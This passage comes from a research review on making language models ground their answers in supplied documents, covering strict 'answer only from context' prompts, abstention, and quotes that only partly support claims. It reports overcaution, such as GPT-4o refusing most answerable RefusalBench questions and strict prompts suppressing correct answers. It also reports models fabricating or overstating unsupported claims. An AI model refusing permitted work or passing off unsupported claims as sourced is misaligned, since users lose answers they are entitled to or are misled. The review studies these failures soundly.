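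Removing the bridge passage typically cut the odds of the answer by a factor of about 3 to 7, and removing the passage with the final fact cut them by a factor of about 90 to 340. When the passages were instead weakened only as the model chose its answer, weakening the final-fact passage cut the odds by a factor of about 30 to 110, but weakening the bridge passage cut them by a factor of 1.5 at most. By then, information from the bridge passage had probably already influenced the model's internal state.

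A single swap can therefore make a two-step answer look better grounded than it is. If the experimenter changes "60" to "90" in the schedule and the answer changes to match, the model has used the schedule. It may still have picked Category B by luck, or because that row came first. Testing the choice of category requires a separate edit that moves the flat to Category C.

Large changes in the odds often did not change the answer. Weakening both passages together changed the chosen token for only 8% to 12% of the MuSiQue questions. When the passages named a different answer, the models' preference between the two candidates followed the passages only about half the time. Without any evidence, the models preferred the right candidate for 63% to 77% of the questions, so some of the answers must have been easy to guess or known from training.

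Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when two sources conflict, as they do when a quote is edited while the lease stays visible. They marked one source as primary, but the models favoured its answer for only 28% to 35% of the questions. Weakening that source clearly lowered support for its answer, so the models were not ignoring it. Still, a label such as "primary source" or "extracted evidence" may not be enough to make a model follow one passage over another that contradicts it.

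These interventions support a causal claim more directly than any test of citations, but the claim again concerns passages in the prompt. A copied quote is also text that the model can attend to, so it could plausibly affect the answer in the same way. These experiments did not test how much the quote adds when the original passage is still there, or how larger models behave.

### Evidence before, during or after the answer

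A quote that comes after an answer cannot have caused it, but that does not settle which order gives better answers or better quotes. Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Attribute or Abstain*, compared three ways of combining the steps:

- the model answers, and search software then looks for supporting passages;
- the model answers and cites numbered passages in the same reply;
- search software picks passages, and the model answers from those alone.

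The experiments used six tasks with long documents: answering questions about scientific papers, answering questions about Wikipedia articles, classifying the findings of scientific studies, checking claims, judging statements about contracts, and summarizing government reports. The scores below are averages over the six tasks, out of 100. The "Evidence" score measures how well the cited passages support the response or match passages chosen by annotators.

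| Model | Answer score: evidence after / during / before | Evidence score: after / during / before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54.8 / 55.0 / 49.0 | 47.2 / 60.3 / 44.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.2 / 49.5 / 47.2 | 48.3 / 52.3 / 45.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 61.7 / 62.5 / 54.2 | 57.2 / 68.3 / 54.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.2 / 39.8 / 38.5 | 46.2 / 26.3 / 44.5 |
| Longchat-7B | 32.5 / 31.5 / 29.7 | 40.5 / 10.5 / 36.3 |

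Citing while answering gave the best evidence for the two large models and for Flan-T5-XL, a small model with extra training on these tasks. For the two small models without such training, adding evidence after answering worked much better, probably because they were poor at following the citation instructions. Shortening the document to ten passages beforehand raised GPT-3.5's evidence score for citing while answering to 56.2 but lowered GPT-4's to 57.0.

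The answers hardly changed between the first two methods. On the contract task, which is closest to the tenant's, GPT-4's evidence score rose from 50 to 64 when it cited passages itself, while its answer score went from 66 to 63. That three-point drop is small for a test with 100 examples. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a capable model can supply passages that match its answer, but gives little sign that doing so improves the answer.

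In the best-performing method, the model wrote each statement before the numbers of the supporting passages, so it was not strictly extracting evidence first. Only the third method put evidence first, and it had the lowest answer score for every model. But it relied on search software and usually gave the model just two passages, so its low scores mainly reflect incomplete selection. On the scientific papers, GPT-4 was also worse at recognizing unanswerable questions with this method, scoring 56 compared with 71 when it cited while answering.

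Buchmann and colleagues examined GPT-3.5's answers about scientific papers without editing any evidence. They read the 50 answers that had the weakest support from their citations. The cited passages were insufficient in 46 cases, yet many of the answers were correct. The model must have got those answers at least partly from something it had not cited, either elsewhere in the paper or in its training.

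A later comparison seems to favour adding citations after writing the answer. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, tested four methods of each kind on four datasets, nearly always with Llama-3.1-8B. Human raters found every claim backed by its cited source in 78% of outputs when the citations came afterwards and 69% when the model cited while writing. This agrees with Buchmann and colleagues' results for small models without extra training, so it may not carry over to larger ones. The methods also differed in more than timing, since one that cited afterwards searched repeatedly and verified its citations.

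Some of the automatic scores are hard to interpret. On FEVER, the set of claims that Parvez also used, citing while writing scored 94% for citation correctness and 27% for coverage. Saxena and colleagues define correctness as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of citations that are right) and recall (the share of the right citations that the model found). They define coverage in almost the same words as recall. If the two are the same, a coverage of 27% would limit correctness to 43% even with perfect precision:

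2 · 1 · 0.27 / (1 + 0.27) ≈ 0.43.

The human ratings are safer to use. They concern whether citations match the claims, not whether the cited text caused them.

*GenerationPrograms* (2025) describes a method that takes a finished text and aims to identify the sources that contributed to it. The system writes a series of operations that would rebuild the text from source sentences. Its sentence-level citations scored 47.4 out of 100 for agreement with the reference citations, compared with 7.8 for the next-best method. But operations that could have produced a sentence may differ from the process that did, just as clause 14 could have produced "60 days" in a reply that came from training.

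In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin and colleagues had the same Gemini model either select passages before writing or cite whole documents while writing. This is the best comparison here of true evidence-first writing, because the model itself selects the passages. The benefit of selecting first depended on the task and the measure. For answers to questions, word overlap with the reference answers was 38.6 when the model selected first, 35.2 when it cited while writing, and 33.1 when it gave no citations. For summaries, the scores were nearly equal, at 19.5, 20.3 and 19.0. Human raters found the evidence-first answers slightly less helpful, at 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.7.

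Selecting evidence before writing made the citations more complete. Every answer sentence had a citation when the model selected first, whereas 26.9% had none when it cited while writing. Selecting first also improved how well the citations supported the answers, but not the summaries. The two methods also differed in how much text each citation covered, so order alone may not explain these results.

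The selected passages could at least influence the sentences that followed, but Slobodkin and colleagues did not test whether changing a passage changed the sentence. In the tenant's case, that test would mean editing clause 14 after the model selected it but before the model wrote the answer.

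## Telling the model to answer only from the context

Evidence-extraction prompts usually also tell the model to answer only from the passages it extracts, and to say so if it finds none. This instruction is meant to keep knowledge from training out of the answer, but it can also suppress answers that the text supports, much as Claude 2.1 tended not to answer from a single out-of-place sentence.

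In tests that didn't ask for quotes first, telling the model to answer only from the context usually reduced unsupported answers. In the most detailed test, it also reduced the number of correct answers, by between almost nothing and about a fifth, depending on the model and the length of the text.

### Invented facts in Balzac's novels

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested an instruction that includes the words "Don't make it up". They hid invented facts about the characters in *La Comédie humaine*, Honoré de Balzac's cycle of novels and stories, which runs to about two million tokens. A model could not have learned these facts in training, even if it was trained on the novels. The researchers shortened the text to each target length by summarizing it piece by piece.

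The models took quizzes of 30 questions, apparently ten of each of three kinds. Literal extraction questions ask for a fact that the text states outright. Inference questions ask for a conclusion that follows from one or more stated facts. The third kind asks for information that isn't in the story, and the right response is to say so. The paper calls the score on this third kind "faithfulness", but it measures how well a model avoids fabrication, not how much its answers depend on the evidence. GPT-5-mini marked every answer right or wrong against a key, and a human checker agreed with 59 of 60 sampled marks.

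In the main experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili put all the invented facts in a single paragraph. They placed it at ten depths in texts of ten lengths, up to each model's limit, and ran every combination with two prompts. Each average over all lengths therefore covers 100 quizzes, or about 1,000 answers of each kind. Each score at full length covers about 100 answers.

The plain prompt told the model to review the story and find the relevant information. If the story did not state an answer, the model was to give the most logical answer it could clearly infer, "without adding new assumptions". The strict prompt kept these instructions and added that if the story neither stated nor implied the answer, the model must write "Not mentioned in the text or story." It also prohibited assumptions, inferences beyond the text and hallucinations.

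The added lines let the model abstain and also forbid it to guess, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Both prompts told the model to output only its answers, and no reply contained written evidence, so the comparison tests the restriction without extraction. Adding a request for quotes might reduce the drawback by making the model look again for the relevant sentence, or it might make the drawback worse.

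### Gains and losses by model

The table shows percentages of correct responses, with the plain prompt first and the strict prompt second.

| Model and text length | Literal extraction | Inference | Avoiding fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini, all lengths | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini, 272,000 tokens | 89 → 72 | 88 → 68 | 73 → 90 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, all lengths | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |
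| DeepSeek-v3.2, 128,000 tokens | 99 → 97 | 92 → 94 | 84 → 86.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, all lengths | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku, all lengths | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |

ChatGPT-5-mini changed most. Averaged over all lengths, it gained about 16 points on the unanswerable questions and lost 6 and 4 on the other two kinds, which looks like a reasonable trade. At full length, it answered "Not mentioned" more readily but was no better at recognizing when that was correct. It gained 17 points on the unanswerable questions and lost 17 and 20 on the others, which would lower its share of correct responses from 83% to 77% if the three kinds of question were equally common.

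A model that answers "Not mentioned" to everything would score 100% for avoiding fabrication and zero on the rest, so the fabrication score means little on its own. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking". They attribute ChatGPT-5-mini's lost answers to needless refusals, which fits the pattern, but don't report how many were refusals and how many were mistakes.

DeepSeek-v3.2's score for avoiding fabrication rose 4.5 points with almost no loss elsewhere, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Gemini-2.5-flash and Claude-4.5-haiku barely changed. The paper reports better faithfulness for Claude under the strict prompt, although Claude's average fell slightly. Gemini still failed on 13% of the unanswerable questions, even though the prompt strictly prohibited making things up. All four were cheaper models of 2025, chosen because companies use such models for high-volume work.

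### When the facts cluster in the middle

In another experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten fact sentences through a text at each model's full length. They tried nine patterns, including spreading the sentences evenly, concentrating them near the start and clustering them in the middle. The table gives some of ChatGPT-5-mini's scores, again with the plain prompt first.

| Position of the facts | Literal extraction | Inference | Avoiding fabrication |
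|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 100 → 70 | 90 → 90 | 40 → 90 |
| Mostly near the start | 90 → 90 | 100 → 100 | 80 → 90 |
| Mostly at the two ends | 100 → 70 | 100 → 60 | 60 → 60 |
| Clustered in the middle (normal curve) | 60 → 0 | 60 → 0 | 80 → 100 |
| Clustered in the middle (Lorentzian curve) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 100 → 100 |

The paper says the strict prompt drove ChatGPT-5-mini's scores to zero when facts clustered in the middle. This is true for the normal curve. With the Lorentzian curve, which has heavier tails, the scores were already zero with the plain prompt, so the strict prompt cannot have caused the failure there.

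The samples are also tiny. Each score comes from one quiz of about ten questions, all answered in the same reply. A model that wrote "Not mentioned" 30 times would get the same 0, 0 and 100, so the fall from 60 to 0 may reflect one decision to decline everything rather than ten separate failures. The paper supports its claim of a collapse with a test that puts the odds of a chance result at about one in 100,000, but the test treats the ten answers as independent. It also compares two positions under the plain prompt, so it doesn't apply to the strict prompt.

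Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suggest that the model's safety filters mistake dense clusters of evidence for noise, but the experiment doesn't test this. DeepSeek-v3.2 extracted at least 90% of the facts from both middle clusters with either prompt, so the problem is not common to all models. The main experiment is better evidence that position matters, because ChatGPT-5-mini's losses under the strict prompt were concentrated in texts above 60% of its limit, with the facts in the middle or later.

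### Strict and flexible grounding

The Balzac experiment used invented facts, so models could not answer from their training. With most real documents, a model already knows some of the answers, and a strict prompt also keeps it from using that knowledge. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with three older models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B.

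They split 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 HotpotQA questions into about 35,000 smaller ones, called facets. A search program retrieved five short passages for each facet, and the models then answered it in three ways:

- from the passages only, writing NO_ANSWER if they did not clearly support an answer (strict);
- from the passages and general knowledge together (flexible);
- without any passages.

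Elchafei and colleagues labeled each facet by comparing the three results. "Evidence failure" means the search found nothing relevant and the strict prompt produced NO_ANSWER. "Evidence overridden" means the search found relevant passages but the model relied on its training instead. They identify an override when the strict prompt fails but one of the other two succeeds. Overrides made up 28.4% of the medical facets and 42.3% of the HotpotQA facets, compared with 7.0% and 5.8% for evidence failure. They conclude that models ignore good evidence far more often than the search fails to find it.

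The labels do not support that conclusion. The strict prompt will also fail and the flexible one succeed when the passages are on topic but lack the answer and the model already knows it. One of the paper's examples seems to be such a case. The facet is whether Billy Vessels won the Heisman Trophy, an American football award. The strict prompt produced NO_ANSWER, and the other two produced the correct "yes". The paper labels this an override but explains that the retrieved evidence was insufficient to fully support the answer, in which case the model followed the strict prompt.

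The rates of evidence failure raise a further doubt. All three models used the same search method, so a measure of failed searches should give similar results for each, but on the medical facets the rates were 0.1% for Llama, 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 20.6% for Gemini. Abbas and colleagues' test with edited numbers shows more directly whether a model overrides a passage. In that test, the remembered number appeared in at most about 16% of classifiable cases.

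Answers scored higher with the flexible prompt. On hard HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o mini's F1 was 0.41 with the strict prompt and 0.61 with the flexible one, while Gemini's was 0.47 and 0.58. On complex medical questions, Gemini's score rose from 0.18 to 0.36. On this evidence, the flexible prompt is the better choice for someone who wants the right answer regardless of its source, although answers to about 30% of questions scored lower with it.

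For a reader who needs grounded answers, the comparison is biased because NO_ANSWER scores zero even when the passages lack the answer, while a correct answer from memory gets full marks. One question asks for the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier, and the reference answer is "Serb". GPT-4o mini answered NO_ANSWER with the strict prompt and "Bosnian" with the flexible prompt, and both scored 0. With no passages, it answered "Serb" and scored 1. The false answer therefore scored the same as the abstention, and the only answer to receive credit was the one given without a source.

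Gemini also did better on the hard questions with no passages (0.52) than with passages and the strict prompt. This comparison changes the instruction as well as the context, so it doesn't show that the passages did harm. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, made the same kind of comparison and retracted the result. He gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 125 questions with facts from Wikidata, a public database. In his first analysis, the facts seemed to hurt on questions that needed three or four steps. When both sides of the comparison used the strict prompt, the facts helped on questions of up to three steps, and the result for four steps was inconclusive.

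When given no facts, models told to answer only from the provided facts had an F1 of 0.035, compared with 0.299 when they could use their own knowledge. The lower score counts as worse when scoring for accuracy, but it is close to the ideal result for a question meant to be answered from the context.

It is harder to establish how much the instruction lowers scores when the right facts are present. The scores were 0.579 with the strict prompt and 0.627 with a permissive one. But only the strict prompt required a fixed layout with a list of evidence, and changing how the scoring program parsed free-form answers made the strict prompt score higher. Canedo therefore treats the loss as unmeasured. Elchafei and colleagues' prompts differed less in layout, since both asked for one or two sentences.

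Canedo's strict prompt also included an instruction to list the facts used, after the answer. Listing the facts first raised the share that matched the supplied ones by 2.8 percentage points and lowered F1 by 0.021. Both changes are small, but they give no sign that listing the facts first offsets any loss of accuracy a strict instruction may cause.

### Questions whose answers are missing

A more direct way to find unsupported answers is to ask about something the documents do not contain. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial systems this way in August 2026. The researchers collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions. They found that 18 of the documents did not contain the expected answer and kept those questions as "canaries". Any answer to a canary counts as a violation, even if it is true. Each system faced 54 canary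 trials, three for each of the 18 questions.

| System and underlying model | Canaries answered | True answers among them | Accuracy on all questions | Abstentions on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 (16.7%) | 6 | 86.6% | 11.1% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 12 (22.2%) | 6 | 94.8% | 3.3% |
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | 53 (98.1%) | 33 | 96.8% | 0.2% |

The Google system had the highest accuracy and the highest violation rate. Its 33 true answers to the canaries were unsupported but still counted in full toward accuracy. The other 20 were false, which lowered accuracy no more than abstaining would have.

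The two lower rates differ by only one question in 18, so only the Google system's rate is clearly different from the others. As they disclose, do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai.

The study did not measure the effect of changing the prompt, though its released code includes a stricter version that the researchers did not run. The Google and OpenAI systems received the same instruction to stay with the documents and decline otherwise, but still differed by 76 points. The CustomGPT.ai system declined most often, even though it never received the instruction to decline because of a limitation the researchers discovered afterwards. The underlying model and the rest of the system evidently matter a great deal, and the instruction alone guarantees little.

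Having evidence to cite did not prevent errors either. Outside the canaries, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers came with citations, and all of Google's came with retrieved passages. Many of these errors are probably of the "Alan Shearer" kind, where the passage is real but does not settle the question.

Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) varied the prompt in *Know Or Not*. They built 331 questions from official guidance in Singapore on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. For each question, they removed the entry that contained the answer and gave GPT-4o other entries from the same collection. The basic prompt asked it to cite sources and to say when it found nothing relevant. The conservative prompt told it to rely strictly on the context and abstain if the information was missing.

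Under the conservative prompt, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 40% to 61% with the five most similar entries as context, and from 27% to 49% with the whole remaining collection. It still answered 39% of the questions without support in the first setting and 51% in the second. Those answers were usually bad. With five entries, only about a third were even partly correct under the conservative prompt. Together, the abstention and correctness rates for that setting imply that mostly incorrect answers fell from about 42% of all questions to 26%. The context never contained the answer, so the experiment could not show how many good answers the conservative prompt would suppress when the context does contain them.

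Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in *RefusalBench*. They altered answerable questions and their passages, with changes ranging from a slight ambiguity that a competent model should resolve to a contradiction or missing fact that makes an answer impossible. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. This is nearly the reverse of its behaviour in Foo and colleagues' test. The *RefusalBench* prompt gave the model a set of specific refusal codes, which may have encouraged it to refuse, and even the answerable questions could contain a small defect. A refusal rate measured with one prompt and one set of documents is therefore a poor guide to the rate with others.

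A smaller test found a better balance between unsupported answers and needless refusals. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older GPT models 50 items, ten of them answerable. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut unsupported answers from 30–50% of items to 0–6%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each refused one of the ten answerable questions. With only ten such questions, the true rate of needless refusal could be well below or well above 10%.

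Newer models do not always abstain more readily. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) varied what a search tool returned to models when the collection did not contain the answer. Claude Haiku and Qwen3-8B abstained 83.7% of the time when the tool refused with an explanation, 79.5% when it refused without one, and 79.4% when it returned an empty list. A soft warning that left the passages visible raised abstention by only 4.8 points, to 29.2%. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili had proposed softer wording to recover lost answers, with more fabrication as the tradeoff. This result suggests that the increase in fabrication could be large.

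By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave correct answers with no supporting passage to 39% of the unanswerable questions when the tool refused and 37% when it didn't. These models know more, so they can answer more questions without the documents, and their unsupported answers are more often true. A test that counts only false answers would miss most of these unsupported answers.

Leaving out the instruction to abstain is risky. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to write "I don't know" for unanswerable questions. When they tested the model without the instruction, it handled none of the unanswerable questions correctly.

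### The cost of a fabrication and of a needless refusal

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace part of the problem to how most tests are scored. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Developers who train and select models on such tests will tend to get models that guess. Context-based questions also reward answering from memory, because a correct answer earns the point whether or not the context supports it.

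A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score of answering is

p − k(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is greater than k / (k + 1). Do Rosario and colleagues set k to 4, so answering pays only above 80% confidence, and they also counted every answer to a canary as wrong. The choice of k affects the ranking. The Google system scored higher than CustomGPT.ai's at k = 4 (0.793 and 0.767) but lower at k = 9 (0.588 and 0.645). From their published scores, the two would tie at a penalty of about 5.6. OpenAI's system led at all four penalties they tried.

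The same reasoning can decide between a plain and a strict prompt. Let u be the share of questions that the context cannot answer, g the drop in fabrications on those questions, and h the rise in needless refusals on the others. If a fabrication costs F and a needless refusal costs R, the strict prompt is worth using when

F / R > (1 − u)h / (u · g).

The Balzac scores give g directly. If the answers lost under the strict prompt were all refusals, h is the average of the losses on extraction and inference. The table shows how many times worse a fabrication must be than a needless refusal for the strict prompt to be worth using.

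| Model and text length | One question in three unanswerable | One question in 20 unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2, all lengths | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini, all lengths | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini, full length | 2.2 | 21 |

For DeepSeek-v3.2, the strict prompt is worth using even if a fabrication is no worse than a refusal. For ChatGPT-5-mini, whether it is worth using depends on the task. A clerk recording a thousand leases might accept a ratio of 21, since an invented clause could go unnoticed for years, while a refusal means someone spends a few minutes reading the lease. A tenant whose lease almost certainly contains a notice clause would benefit less from the strict prompt, particularly if a quote makes a wrong answer easy to spot. The share of unanswerable questions matters as much as the relative harm of fabrications and refusals. Tests with many unanswerable questions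 make strict prompts look better than they would be in a collection that answers nearly every question.

Ideally, a user could state the required confidence in the prompt and the model would adjust. In earlier attempts to train this, models behaved much the same whatever target the prompt gave. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a training step that rescaled the rewards and so mostly erased the difference between mild and severe penalties. After they removed that step and limited the largest penalties, a small Qwen3 model responded to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the highest target. Training also rewarded correct answers whether or not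 a supplied text supported them, so a model trained this way could still answer the tenant from memory if it was confident enough.

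## Exact quotes that support only part of a claim

If the tenant's model answers "60 days, by registered post" and quotes clause 14 word for word, the quote supports only the 60 days, because the clause doesn't mention registered post.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often exact quotes in answers to medical questions support only part of a claim. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Most of the missing support was elsewhere in the text the researchers supplied.

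### One set of guideline sections for fourteen models

The researchers, based at Johns Hopkins University, used four guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association on heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They sampled 74 subsections and had GPT-4o mini write 222 questions, three about each subsection. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss a decision with a patient.

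DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the relevant sections once for each question, and all fourteen models answered from that selection, so differences between models come from how they answered and quoted rather than how well they searched. In trials, about 92% of DeepSeek's selections included the subsection the question was based on.

The prompt asked for two or three short sentences based only on the supplied sections. After each claim, the model had to add a marker with the section's identifier and a short verbatim quote. This tests quoting evidence while answering rather than extracting it beforehand, although thirteen of the models reasoned before replying and could have picked out passages then.

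Each answer went through four checks:

1. Is the sentence a claim? A program removes the quotes and splits the answer into sentences. DeepSeek then discards sentences that state nothing checkable, such as introductions and refusals.
2. Does the claim have a quote? A quote counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. Is the quote verbatim? A program looks for it in the cited section, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and similar formatting. It also accepts an ellipsis between passages that appear in the right order.
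4. Does the quote support every point in the claim? DeepSeek sees the question, the claim and its verbatim quotes, but not the guideline.

The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that remained after each check, with partial and full support listed separately.

| Model | Claims | Any quote | Verbatim quote | At least partial support | Full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 568 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 |
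| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |

All 1,065 of Opus 5's quotes passed the verbatim check, and 645 of its 658 claims had at least one quote. But at the last check, the quotes fully supported only 244 claims (37%). Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had similar results, with full support for 33% to 36% of their claims.

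Haiku 4.5 had trouble earlier in the process, where about 31% of its quotes failed the verbatim check. It sometimes ended with a recap that had no quotes. It also tended to work quotes into its own sentences, so little text remained after the program removed them. Its 24.9% covers only the sentences that qualified as claims, which were fewer than half.

GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest score, 13.2%, partly because it often put all its quotes at the end of the answer. When the researchers let a quote count for up to five preceding claims, the share of the model's claims with a verbatim quote rose from 36% to 63%. Readers could still use those quotes but would have to work out which claim each one supported.

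### Missing details and overstatements

In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should receive advice about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, starting at 12 weeks' gestation, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition. The quote it gave covers the advice, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. A nurse could confirm the dose from the quote but would have to open the guideline to check the timing.

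Zhang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shortfall:

- An unsupported addition is a point that the quote doesn't cover, such as 12 weeks' gestation or registered post.
- Strength inflation makes a statement firmer. For example, a lease says that the landlord "may" keep part of the deposit, and the answer says that the landlord "will".
- Scope inflation applies a statement too widely. If clause 22 allows 30 days' notice after a job transfer, an answer that gives every tenant this right has inflated its scope.
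- A causal upgrade presents an association as a cause. A quote might link a diet with lower blood pressure, while the claim says that the diet lowers it.

Across the fourteen models, 3,145 claims with a verbatim quote fell short in one of these ways, and 87% of the shortfalls were unsupported additions. Strength inflation accounted for 9%, scope inflation for 4%, and causal upgrades for only 12 claims. The judge recorded one kind of shortfall per claim and chose the overstatement when a claim had both an overstatement and an addition, so additions may be more common than this. Outright contradiction occurred in two of 7,049 claims.

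When a claim adds something the quote doesn't cover, a longer quote may supply the missing support. A longer quote usually won't fix an overstatement, because the original quote already covers the point and the claim has to change.

A sentence counts as one claim however many points it makes, so a single missing detail keeps it from being fully supported. If the quotes cover each point with probability s, and the points are independent, they cover all n points with probability

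sⁿ.

If s is 0.8, the quotes fully support a sentence with one point 80% of the time, but a sentence with four points only 41% of the time. An answer can therefore get a low score even when the quotes support most of its content.

Of Opus 5's claims with verbatim quotes, 52% had at least 35 words, compared with 29% for GPT-5.4 and 11% for GPT-5-mini. But even when a claim had fewer than 25 words, Opus 5's quotes fully supported it only 59% of the time, compared with 81% for each of the other two models.

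If Opus 5's claims had the same mix of short, medium and long lengths as GPT-5.4's, and its success rate at each length stayed the same, about 45% of its quoted claims would be fully supported, up from 38%. GPT-5.4's rate is 77%, so on this rough estimate, claim length explains about a sixth of the gap between the two models.

Opus 5 attached about 285 characters of quotation to each claim, compared with about 230 for GPT-5-mini. But Opus 5's claims were nearly 50% longer, so it quoted somewhat less relative to their length.

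### When the missing support is elsewhere in the text

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing support. They gave DeepSeek each partially supported claim that had an unsupported addition, along with all the sections the answering model had received. They asked DeepSeek to copy out text that supported the whole claim, and a program checked that the copied text was exact.

For Opus 5, this succeeded for 316 of 345 claims. Adding these to the 244 that already had full support raised its score from 37.1% to 85.1%. The scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini rose to just under 93%, so Opus 5 trailed GPT-5.4 by less than 8 points instead of 38.

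Incomplete quotation is therefore a different problem from fabrication, but a tenant who sees only clause 14 can't tell which has occurred. If clause 15 requires registered post, the lease supports the answer the tenant received, and the model only needs to quote clause 15 as well. If no clause mentions registered post, the model has made up the requirement and should delete it.

After the second search, 98 of Opus 5's claims were still without confirmed support:

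- 54 overstated something in the quote;
- 29 contained an addition for which DeepSeek found no support;
- 13 had no quote;
- 2 had a quote that supported none of the claim.

The 29 additions, about 4% of all Opus 5's claims, are the clearest candidates for fabrication. The search did not cover the last two groups, and some of the claims in them may also be grounded. Finding support for a claim also doesn't show that Opus 5 used it, since the model could have known the detail from training.

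The score of 85.1% may also be too high, because DeepSeek both found the text and decided that it was sufficient, while the program checked only the wording. Demir and Canbaz (2026) found in *When Citations Mislead?* that language models can too readily accept a claim that a text does not address. They gave seven models the full text of decisions from New York's highest court and asked whether the text supported, contradicted or did not address each of 3,396 claims.

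The best model was 97% accurate. Overall, the models wrongly accepted 15.4% of the claims that the decisions did not address, compared with 4.3% of those that the decisions contradicted. The rate for unaddressed claims ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of these claims had a plausible extra detail, such as a filing date, similar to an unsupported addition. The models classified these correctly 81% of the time on average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was not tested, so its error rate is unknown.

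Several models accepted a true but unsupported claim that an appeal involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the number of the traffic law, so the models evidently relied on outside information about what that law covers.

Some prompts have the model check its draft and delete any claim without a supporting quote. Which claims it deletes can depend on whether a quote must support all of a claim or only part of it. Anthropic's example of such a prompt, for a press release, doesn't specify that the quote must support every point in a claim.

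Deleting claims without a verbatim quote would remove 13 of the 658 claims in Opus 5's medical answers and leave nearly every addition and overstatement in place. Requiring full support would remove 414, including the 316 for which the second search found support, so a great deal of sound medical advice would be lost. It would be better to search again first, and then delete only the unsupported detail.

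### Asking for quotes that cover every point

Zhang and colleagues also tried changing how the prompt described the quote. The original description asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage". The revised description dropped "SHORT" and asked for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes".

Among claims with verbatim quotes, the share that were fully supported rose for all fourteen models, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. The quotes were 27% longer. Most models attached verbatim quotes to about as many of their claims as before.

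The share of all claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5, from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4, from 78.3% to 88.6% for GPT-5-mini and from 24.9% to 30.9% for Haiku 4.5. It fell from 13.2% to 8.3% for GPT-4.1-mini because fewer of that model's claims had quotes.

Some of Opus 5's gain is probably chance. Two more runs with the original prompt scored 43.4% and 43.2%, bringing its three-run average to 41.2%. Compared with that average, the revised prompt added about 13 points instead of 17. The revised prompt also made two changes at once, asking for full support and no longer asking for a short passage, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

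Even with the revised prompt, the quotes left some part of nearly half of Opus 5's claims unsupported. A prompt for the tenant could go further by making the model separate the points and look for each one:

> For each sentence in your answer, list the separate points it makes. For each point, copy out the words of the lease that support it. If your quotes cover only some of the points, search the other clauses. Then delete any point that still has no support.

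This wording is untested. It would address the most common shortfall, but a model could still misjudge whether a quote supports a point.

### The judge and the questions

To check DeepSeek's verdicts, two of the study's authors labelled 70 claim-quote pairs without seeing its labels. They agreed with DeepSeek on 91% and 89% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86 for one author and 0.81 for the other.

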